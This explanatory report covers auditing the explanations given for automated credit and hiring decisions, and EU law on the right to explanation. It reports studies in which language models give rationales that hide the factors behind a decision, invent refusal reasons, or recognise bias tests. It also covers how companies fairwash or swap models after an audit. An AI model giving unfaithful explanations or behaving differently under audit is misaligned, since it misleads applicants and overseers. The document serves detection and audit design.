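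To see what the program might miss, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to use certain factors. The program found 34 of the 40 biases that Gemma was told to hide, and correctly discarded all 40 that Gemma was told to state. It missed six because the checking model wrongly labelled the rationales as citing the factor. On 100 rationales that two people had also labelled, the checking model's labels matched theirs 84 per cent of the time.

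The program counts a factor as cited even when the rationale dismisses it as irrelevant, which is a weakness. Grok mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary rationales, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1, and the program reported no hidden factors in Grok's admissions decisions. In loan cases, however, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and added that it was irrelevant. If the background does change the decision, a rationale that denies its influence is more misleading than one that doesn't mention it, so an auditor should count denials separately.

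Training a model to reason did not make its rationales more faithful in this study. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct come from the same base model, but only QwQ had extra training in reasoning. Each model had three hidden factors in its loan decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Chua and Evans, who planted hints in questions, such as a professor's supposed answer. In that experiment, reasoning models acknowledged the hints in 59 per cent of cases and other models in 7 per cent. A planted hint may be easier to name than an association the model learned in training.

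The program can test only the factors that a language model proposes, and its edits may change more than intended. Fluent Spanish, for example, is a skill, but it may also suggest that a candidate is Hispanic. In a small follow-up with four other models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect, so ethnicity is probably part of the explanation. Arcuschin and colleagues present each result as something to investigate, not as a finding of discrimination. A lender might defend a preference for clearly written applications but would find it much harder to defend a preference for applicants of a particular religion.

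### Reasons for refusing a mortgage

Language models can also choose reason codes, which makes their reasons easier to count. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) created 8,373 pairs from real mortgage applications that US lenders had refused in 2023. One version in each pair kept the original neighbourhood, which was largely Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other had figures from a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar average income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, loan, debts and deposit stayed the same. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents but not the applicant's race. A model that refused the loan had to choose its reasons from the nine codes lenders use in their official reports.

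The study used four small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Each model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, so the change of neighbourhood caused every difference. The researchers compared results in 15 combinations of five states and three minority groups. The last two columns of the table cover cases in which the model refused both versions. They count the combinations in which the minority version got significantly more reasons, or got the reason "Other" significantly more often.

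| Model | Average gap in refusal rates | More reasons | More "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 14 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The largest gap, 20.6 points, came from Llama-3.1-8B on applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The model refused 54.7 per cent of the originals and 34.0 per cent of the versions with a white neighbourhood.

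On the same New York applications, Mistral refused 20.9 per cent whether the neighbourhoods were Hispanic or white, so an audit of decisions alone would have found no difference. But it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic neighbourhoods and 2.56 for the white ones. It chose "Other" in 51.3 per cent of refusals for Hispanic neighbourhoods (about 40) and 7.7 per cent for white ones (about 6). An applicant who is told that their debt ratio is too high can check the figure and try to reduce it, but "Other" gives them nothing to check. US rules require lenders to give specific reasons.

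Some of the specific reasons had no basis in the file. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods in 13 of the 15 combinations, although the loan was the same share of the property's value in both versions. The prompts contained no credit history, but Llama-Open-Finance-8B gave it as a reason in 52.6 per cent of refusals for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9 per cent for their white counterparts. The difference suggests bias, but about half of the refusals in each group cited information that the prompts did not contain.

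Agarwal and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with those the real lenders had reported. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of reasons on both lists by the number on either. If the lender cited debt and collateral, and the model cited debt, credit history and insufficient cash, they share one reason out of four, so the score is 0.25. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Low scores are unsurprising, since the lenders had seen credit scores and other details that the models lacked. Comparing the two versions is more informative. For three of the models, agreement was slightly lower with the minority neighbourhood, by 0.008 to 0.023 on average, even though the lender had assessed that version, so the extra reasons were mostly not ones the lender had reported.

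Instructions against bias had mixed effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Across the four models, 20 of 60 combinations had significantly more "Other" for minority neighbourhoods. A general instruction to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act increased that number to 35, while the instruction to ignore the neighbourhood reduced it to 15. A lender that adds such an instruction should therefore recheck both the decisions and the reasons.

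These results may overstate what would happen in practice. With so little financial information, the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a complete file. The researchers also used a different prompt format from the one in the models' training, which may have weakened the instructions against bias. A lender could leave the percentage of minority residents out of the prompt, although an address might still convey similar information.

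### Explanations of unequal quality

Two applicants can get the same decision but explanations of different quality. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave 80 short cases about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk to five models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B). Each case had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details, and each prompt stated the decision and asked for an explanation. Because the models did not make the decisions, the study measures how they write about different people, not whether their explanations are faithful.

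Veldanda reports significant differences on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level, with p-values below 10⁻⁶². But these tests use only the size of each difference, not its direction. If one explanation has 100 words and the other 110, the difference counts as 10 whichever group got the longer one. Because these values are never negative, the tests would give a significant result even if the wording varied at random. Comparing two names from the same group would have shown how much variation to expect, but the study did not do this.

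Differences that include direction are more useful but much weaker. Of 25 comparisons, four were significant at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone would produce about one. Women got explanations that were 17 words longer on average and contained 1.25 more distinct reasons. Muslims got 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than Christians, but that rests on only eight cases. Racial minorities and white people did not differ significantly. Nobody rated the explanations for usefulness, so it is unclear whether the longer ones were better. Agarwal and colleagues' results on "Other" are stronger evidence of unequal quality, because the direction is consistent and the disadvantage to the applicant is obvious.

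### How the format of an audit changes the result

An organisation might ask a model for a rationale in the hope that it will decide more carefully. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models and 4,100 synthetic résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names, but languages, hobbies and volunteering hinted at ethnicity and gender. The models judged them with and without first writing two or three sentences of explanation. With explanations, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points when models compared two résumés at a time. When they scored each résumé separately, the gap in how often groups got the top score rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points. Some models became fairer and others less fair, with no significant overall trend. The models tended to favour Chinese and white men, so the preference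 for women and minorities found in the other hiring studies is not universal.

Karvonen and Marks found that the answer format had larger effects, but these depended on the rest of the prompt. Three leading models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta's company culture and they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. An audit that uses one answer format may therefore get the wrong result for an employer whose system uses the other. The safest course is to test with the organisation's own prompt, answer format and settings.

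Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the names in hiring, lending and medical triage cases and asked the models for a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white candidates was 0.2 points, with a margin of error under half a point.

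This is encouraging, but it does not show that newer models have overcome the problem Karvonen and Marks found. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without company details, and the older models also showed little bias with such prompts. The researchers also asked for numbers only and switched off reasoning where they could, so their study does not test whether these models write faithful rationales.

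The way the audit presented the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the difference could be due to chance. When the four applications differed only in names that suggested different races, the models ranked them equally every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not show that the models took special care over race. When asked an open question about the purpose of requests with such near-identical applications, the models described them as fairness or bias tests 89 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when the applications also differed in quality. An audit with realistic, varied applications is therefore less likely to measure how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

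Vohra and Ravikiran also found an error in their own audit. When they reworded the instructions, Black candidates appeared to score about 0.4 points lower than white candidates on a five-point scale. But the schedule that matched names to applications had given the Black candidates weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording almost disappeared.

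## Explanations that mislead, and how to catch them

A lender usually chooses the explanation method, runs it and decides what the applicant sees. The lender also benefits from an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds for complaint. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues call this an adversarial setting, unlike cooperative settings such as debugging.

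A lender can pick a harmless explanation from the many true ones. It can also present a simplified model that treats groups more equally than the real model does, or use a system that behaves differently when someone examines it.

### Picking among true explanations

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that recourse advice is open to a kind of selection they call explanation hacking. They compare it to p-hacking, where a researcher runs many analyses and reports only the one with a significant result. They want explanations to aim at understanding instead.

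In the loan example, the lender can advise the applicant to reduce their debts and never mention the district. A lender using a real model can have far more explanations to choose from. With German credit records and a common type of model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model of these records also worked for another, even though both models had made the same decision about the applicant.

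Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, propose a precise test. A provider has cherry-picked if its own ranking rule puts another explanation higher than the one it gave. Their example is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, whom a model refuses a loan. Five sets of changes would have led to approval, including these three:

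| Changes | Inputs changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| Income €30,000, permanent job, age 35 | 3 | 1.500 |

If the lender's rule is to change as few inputs as possible, it has to give the explanation that mentions sex. If the rule is to minimise distance, with income and age rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the explanation with the permanent job and income of €26,000 has the smaller distance, by 0.019. Both rules are common, so a lender can look at all the explanations, choose one that leaves out sex, and then announce the rule that selects it.

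Hinns and colleagues considered auditors who see only the explanations, auditors who know part of the procedure and auditors who know all of it. Detection of cherry-picking was very limited in practice, and could be difficult even for auditors who knew the whole procedure. Cherry-picking often affected the usual quality measures, such as how realistic the changes are, less than ordinary variation between explanations did. An auditor who can query the model can instead ignore the lender's choice of explanation and run a paired test on sex, which is easier.

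### Simplified models that look fairer than the real one

Fairwashing means explaining a whole model with a simplified imitation that looks fairer than the original. A high fidelity score does not rule this out. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 decisions from the ethnic group concentrated in district D and 1,000 from other applicants. Two simplified models each match 90 per cent of the original model's decisions in each group.

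| | Real model | Honest simplified model | Misleading simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the group | 500 | 500 | 580 |
| Approvals among others | 700 | 660 | 618 |
| Gap in approval rates | 20 points | 16 points | 3.8 points |
| Real approvals it also approves: group / others | | 90% / 90% | 98% / 87% |
| Real refusals it approves: group / others | | 10% / 10% | 18% / 3% |

Comparing fidelity between the groups would reveal nothing here, but the last two rows of the table do. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, built a test called FRAUD-Detect on this comparison:

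1. People who suspect discrimination give the auditor their data and the decisions they received.
2. The auditor obtains a simplified model from the company and runs it on the same data.
3. For each group, the auditor calculates what share of the real approvals the simplified model approves and refuses, and does the same for the real refusals. This gives four rates per group.
4. The auditor combines the differences between the groups' rates into one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the rates are identical and increases as they move apart.
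5. If the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the simplified model as fairwashed.

The auditor calculates the divergence by multiplying each rate in one group by the natural logarithm of its ratio to the corresponding rate in the other group, then adding the four results. In the example, the divergence is 0 for the honest model and about 0.26 for the misleading one. The auditor needs access only to the real model's past decisions, not to the model itself.

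A simplified model built in good faith makes mistakes because it is simple, and these should affect both groups in roughly the same way. To hide a gap in approval rates, a misleading model has to turn refusals into approvals in the disadvantaged group, approvals into refusals in the other group, or both. This makes the rates of these mistakes differ between the two groups.

Even the honest model in the table shows a gap of 16 points instead of 20. Shamsabadi and colleagues proved that some understatement is unavoidable. If a simplified model has the same error rates in both groups, its gap is the real gap multiplied by the difference between the share of real approvals it approves and the share of real refusals it approves. Here that is 20 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 16. Only a perfect imitation would show the full gap. An auditor therefore cannot treat every understated gap as a sign of dishonesty.

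Shamsabadi and colleagues used logistic regression and decision trees to imitate four types of complex model trained on COMPAS, census income and bank marketing data. The divergence rose as they made the simplified models look fairer. For decision trees that imitated a random forest on the COMPAS data, halving the apparent gap quadrupled the divergence.

They also tested how much a company could hide if it knew about the method and kept the divergence below the threshold. One model of the COMPAS data had a real gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, a simplified model with no gap passed the test. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap that passed was 10.7 points, so the company could still hide half of the real gap. The researchers nevertheless call their method robust.

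### Telling a deliberate gap from an ordinary one

The threshold has to be above the divergence that simplification causes in honest explanations, which is not always close to zero. Balagopalan and colleagues found large fidelity gaps between groups in explanations that nobody had manipulated. Using a threshold from another dataset could therefore lead to false accusations or leave real deception undetected.

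It is safer for the auditor to train, say, 200 simplified models on the same decisions, without trying to make them look fair. If their gaps range from 13 to 18 points and the company's model has similar fidelity but a gap of 3.8 points, ordinary error is unlikely to explain the difference. Hinns and colleagues mention a similar earlier proposal to measure the range of fairness among simplified models with similar fidelity.

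An unusual result does not prove intent. An employee may have switched on a fairness setting in the software without realising that it would make the explanation misleading. To establish intent, the auditor would need records of which simplified models the company trained and why it rejected the ones it did not use.

FRAUD-Detect also requires the real decisions, and an auditor who has those can calculate the 20-point gap directly. The test helps the auditor judge whether to believe the company's account of its model, but the auditor does not need that account to find the disparity.

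### Systems that behave differently under examination

LIME and SHAP submit artificial cases to the model, some of which describe people who are very unlikely to exist. The model may treat these cases quite differently from real applicants. Bordt and colleagues point out that a model's owner can change the outputs for these cases, and therefore the explanations, without affecting any real decision.

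The auditor can check an explanation against real applications. If SHAP gives the district no weight, but many decisions change when the auditor replaces the address on real applications with a common one in another district, the explanation is wrong. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tested a quality measure called AXE on models that hid their use of a discriminatory input from LIME and SHAP. AXE always gave explanations that named this input a better score than those that named others. But AXE only scores the explanations it is given, so someone still has to propose the correct one.

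A company can also replace its model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a company could widen the gap between groups if its new model had to agree with the old one only on the cases the auditor had checked. In the loan example, the lender could widen the gap by refusing the 1,500 people it had approved in the disadvantaged group and approving the 1,500 it had refused in the other group. If the auditor checks 1,000 of these 3,000 cases, the lender can still change the other 2,000. The larger group has 5,000 people, so the lender could still widen the gap by at least 2,000 / 5,000, or 40 percentage points.

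This calculation assumes a model flexible enough to treat any two people differently. The possible increase was smaller in experiments with logistic regression and neural networks. Larger audits reduced it further but did not eliminate it. Checking cases near the pass mark worked better than checking random ones.

The calculation also leaves out later checks by the auditor. The lender in this example would have to change a quarter of its 8,000 decisions. If the auditor keeps a copy of the audited model and compares its outputs with the lender's decisions on 11 later applications picked at random, the chance of finding at least one difference is about 96 per cent. If the lender changes fewer decisions, the auditor needs to check more applications. The auditor has to pick them after the lender has made its decisions, or the lender could apply the audited model to those applicants and change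 the other decisions.

Auditors can also use information the company does not have, an approach that *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) formalizes. Verma and colleagues cite research showing that private knowledge can limit manipulation under certain conditions, but that an audit remains vulnerable if it relies on knowledge the company also has.

### Can explanations work when interests conflict?

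Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations produced after the decision cannot serve their legal purposes in adversarial settings. Trust, contestation and recourse all require the explanation to be true. But they argue that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason, only the explanations that several reasonable methods produce. The company chooses the method, its settings, the model and the comparison group, and an outsider has no objective ground for calling these choices wrong.

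Experiments show how little an explanation can reveal. On diabetes data, linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions matched. On breast cancer data, the explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same model trained on random labels.

People often trust another person's explanations because they can test them over a long relationship, in which lying would have serious consequences. But a loan refusal is usually a single exchange. To check whether an explanation has any connection to the model, an examiner must be able to query the model. An examiner with that access can test the model directly for discrimination, so Bordt and colleagues consider the company's explanations useless in that case.

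This argument is strong when a company offers its own explanation as proof of good conduct, but weaker when the explanation counts against the company. If the lender's notice gives the district as the main reason, the applicant can reasonably rely on it, since the lender had no motive to invent it. Most applicants also cannot query the model, so they cannot test it directly. Huang and Grote propose giving applicants a limited number of queries.

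Truthful explanations may still save an examiner time. Yadav and colleagues showed in *XAudit* that they can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. They therefore object mainly to the company's control over the explanation.

### Taking the choices away from the company

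A regulator or auditor could fix the explanation method, its settings, the comparison group and the rule for ranking counterfactuals before the lender makes any decisions. Hinns and colleagues favour standard, reproducible procedures of this kind over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. The procedure has to be fixed in advance because an explanation that the auditor can reproduce may still come from a rule the lender chose after seeing the results. A fixed procedure will suit some cases badly, and the lender can still choose a model that looks good under it.

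The auditor should also choose the cases, preferably real applications. In paired tests, the auditor should change details only to values that are common among similar applicants. How much more the auditor can check depends on access.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations | Look for contradictions between them | There may be too few similar cases |
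| Permission to query the model | Run paired tests and produce new explanations | The lender may use another model for real applicants |
| The model, code and training data | Repeat the training and try other settings | The work may need a large team, and many design choices have no single right answer |
| A log of real decisions and a copy of the model | Check that the audited model made the decisions | The log may be incomplete |

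### Comparing explanations given to different people

Applicants can compare their explanations without the lender's help. Suppose the lender tells one applicant that a debt ratio of 23.3 per cent would have been enough for approval. If the same model refused someone with the same income, credit history and district but a lower debt ratio of 23 per cent, the lender has given a false explanation or made an inconsistent decision.

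In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculated how many cases an auditor needs to estimate how often explanations are wrong. An explanation from LIME or an anchor applies only to cases similar to the one it explains, so the auditor has to find other people in that range, and they are rare. If the range includes one applicant in 1,000, a pool of 1,000 people will contain about one. Halving the share of applicants in the range roughly doubles the number of people needed.

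When a model has many inputs, an explanation can cover a tiny share of the population. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a simple example in which a linear explanation either contradicts the model in at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that maximum coverage is less than one person in a billion. They conclude that groups of users cannot verify explanations in such settings, even when an organisation coordinates them, and that an outside auditor needs more access to the model.

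Their result does not cover SHAP, and they accept that anchors can be checked when a table has few inputs. Pooling can also reveal a few clear contradictions, which are enough to justify asking for a review even if nobody can estimate how common contradictions are.

### Proving which model gave the explanation

Cryptography can prove that an explanation came from a particular model while keeping the model secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIME. A lender first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends the applicant an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the applicant verify, without seeing the weights, that the committed model and the agreed version of LIME produced the explanation. Both sides contribute to the random number that determines LIME's artificial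 cases, so the lender cannot rerun LIME until it gets an explanation it likes.

For small neural networks, producing a proof took 1.17 minutes on average on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took 0.11 seconds. The proof was about 10 kilobytes. At that speed, proofs for the lender's 3,000 refusals would take nearly 60 hours if the server produced them one at a time. A version of LIME that starts from the nearest case with the opposite decision can give more meaningful explanations, but each proof took 4.85 minutes.

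This amount of computation is manageable, but the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers with 16 hidden units, and the random forests had five or six trees. A credit model with several hundred trees would need considerably more computation.

A valid proof in *ExpProof* does not show that the explanation is informative. A company could train its model to make biased decisions with innocent-looking explanations, and every proof would still be valid. Preventing that would require a proof of how the company trained the model, which the paper leaves to other research. The system is most useful together with an audit. If an auditor has directly tested the model the company committed to, the proofs give later applicants evidence that the company is still using it.

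### When applicants act on explanations

A lender may also worry that explanations will help applicants game the model, meaning raise their score without becoming more likely to repay. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh distinguish changing a prediction from changing the outcome it predicts. The refused applicant could raise their score by 0.35 by cutting their debt ratio from 35 to 23.3 per cent, which would also leave them more money each month for repayments. Registering at a relative's address outside district D would raise the score by 0.40 without changing their finances.

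The same change in an input can come with or without real evidence of reliability. Years of careful borrowing lengthen a credit history and provide that evidence, but being added to a relative's old credit card account may only lengthen the recorded history.

Advice can also stop working if many people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that applicants' changes alter the data the lender uses to update its model. The updated model may then refuse people who did what the lender had advised. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have genuine seven-year credit histories and 5 per cent of them default. Another 1,000 raise their recorded histories to seven years through relatives' accounts, but still default at a rate of 15 per cent. The default rate for seven-year histories is now 10 per cent, so an updated model will probably treat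 such histories less favourably, including the genuine ones. If the second 1,000 had instead paid off debts and their default rate had fallen to 5 per cent, the lender would have had no such reason to change the model.

Even when an applicant really improves, the improvement may be small. An applicant who makes the smallest change that reverses the decision ends up exactly at the pass mark, where the lender expects the highest default rate among the people it approves.

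Fear of gaming is a weak reason to withhold explanations from refused applicants. The inputs that are easiest to game tend to be only loosely related to repayment, so applicants have good reason to challenge decisions based on them. If the lender hid its use of an applicant's district, false addresses would be less likely, but the use of district would also be harder to criticize. The lender could instead ask for proof of address or replace district with something more closely related to repayment. An applicant who contests a past refusal also cannot change the information the lender had when it made the decision.

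The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, where a dishonest claimant could use a precise explanation to avoid suspicion next time. An insurer could give claimants the facts it relied on so they can correct errors, and reveal the exact thresholds only to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

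## What the law entitles an affected person to know and to ask for

How much a lender must tell a refused applicant depends on where the applicant lives and, under some laws, on whether a person took part in the decision. In the US, a lender that refuses a loan must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. EU law entitles the applicant to a fuller explanation and to human intervention, but the applicant usually has to ask for them.

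### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on an authorising law, that law must provide the safeguards.

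Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, an organisation must tell anyone who asks whether it makes automated decisions about them, and must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. It normally has a month to answer. Articles 13 and 14 require similar information when the organisation first obtains the data, so a lender's privacy notice should already describe its scoring in general terms. The GDPR does not require the lender to include reasons with a refusal.

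These rights are much weaker if a loan officer really makes the decision, but a lender cannot avoid its obligations just by having an officer sign off on a score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The agency that produces the score can then owe the applicant an explanation.

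### The refused phone contract

The leading ruling on what the explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company had already told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to say no more. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this explanation did not allow her to understand how the score came about. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough,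 even though Dun & Bradstreet had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
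- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to hand over scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that the explanation could be checked. There was good reason to check it, since the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK showed very good credit standing, yet she had lost the contract because of the actual assessment.

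The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. In February 2025 the Court answered that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. It reasoned that the purpose of this right is to let people state their view on a decision and contest it, as Article 22(3) allows, and that they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

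The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, however complex the company's system is. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand how the company used the data, but a press release is not binding.

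The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed this form of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. The Court did not decide whether Dun & Bradstreet had complied, because it only interprets EU law and leaves national courts to apply it.

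### What the refused loan applicant would receive

Printing the loan formula in the example would leave most applicants to work out the result for themselves, even though it fits on one line and the lender might argue that it is not complex. A better answer under the ruling would state that the lender used income, debt ratio, credit history and address, that the application scored −0.35 and needed 0, and what changes would have been enough.

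This limits the lender's freedom to choose a harmless explanation. A letter that mentioned only the debt ratio would fall short because it would not tell the applicant which data the lender had used. The lender could still list the address among the data and give a counterfactual only for the debt ratio. The applicant would then know that the address played some part, but not that a different address would have reversed the refusal.

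The court did not specify how many counterfactuals a company must give, or which ones. But it referred to variations in the data the company took into account, and that data includes the address. An applicant who receives an answer only about debt therefore has a reasonable basis for asking about the address too.

The Court gave people less help with checking whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for the person to verify it, since otherwise a company could give false information. The Court replied that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the real assessment and the result it had given CK. It did not adopt the expert's proposal to give her other people's scores.

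People can also check the data behind a decision, because the general right of access in Article 15 entitles them to a copy of their personal data. An applicant whose true debt ratio is 23 per cent could use the copy to discover that a clerk had entered 35, and then have the record corrected. This right does not depend on automation, so it applies even if a loan officer made the decision.

### How the Court weighs trade secrets

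Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because both sides' interests must be weighed case by case. A company that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation contains other people's personal data.

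EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The exact weights in the loan formula could well qualify. It would be harder to argue that telling one applicant about the use of their address reveals anything of commercial value. The GDPR's preamble says that concern for trade secrets should not lead a company to refuse all information.

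An authority can partly solve the problem of verification by comparing the explanation with the model. Its staff are bound by professional secrecy, so the company loses little by showing them its formula. But the applicant depends on the authority being willing and able to make that comparison, and the process can be slow. CK won in the Austrian federal court in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce that ruling when the Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years later. The disputed contract would have cost about €640 over that period.

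Data protection authorities can order a company to comply and can fine it. People can also sue and claim compensation for damage caused by a breach.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The new wording would list when organisations may make fully automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also establish that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a loan applicant can argue that automatic refusal is unnecessary because a loan officer could have assessed the file. The change would remove that argument, but the draft kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

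The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. This matters for explanations because the right of access covers only personal data. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) summarises the position as protecting business secrets while weakening data protection. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the current Article 22 applies until they adopt a final text.

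### Decisions that people make with a model's help

Two newer EU laws cover some of the decisions that Article 22 leaves out. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. If a lender uses automated processing in any part of its creditworthiness assessment, the applicant may ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to respond, and a review of the assessment and the decision. The lender must also tell a refused applicant about the automated processing and how to contest the result. For the applicant in the example, this is probably the most useful EU law, because it applies even if a loan officer made the final decision.

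Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also lets an affected person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text.

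Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants, or decide on access to education and public benefits. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can still be high-risk when a human is involved (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). Article 86 therefore applies when a recruiter reads a model's score and then decides. It does not give the rejected candidate a right to a human review or a new decision.

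Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. A refused loan applicant would usually rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive instead. The article matters more for people, such as job applicants, who have no equivalent of the credit directive and face a decision that a person made with a model's help.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July, but for the systems in Annex III it postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it was not postponed.

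Article 86 probably cannot help anyone in practice yet. Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. In the *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states, the European Commission said that no system counts as high-risk until that section applies. Article 86 might therefore apply, but without practical effect. The Commission was discussing its original proposal, which had a more flexible timetable, but the adopted regulation postpones the same section, so the reasoning still holds.

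A claimant could make the weaker argument that Annex III already lists the systems and that Parliament and the Council chose not to postpone Article 86. It is weaker because the article requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed, and because the Commission's view would not bind a court. Until a court decides otherwise, basing a challenge on Article 86 alone would be unwise.

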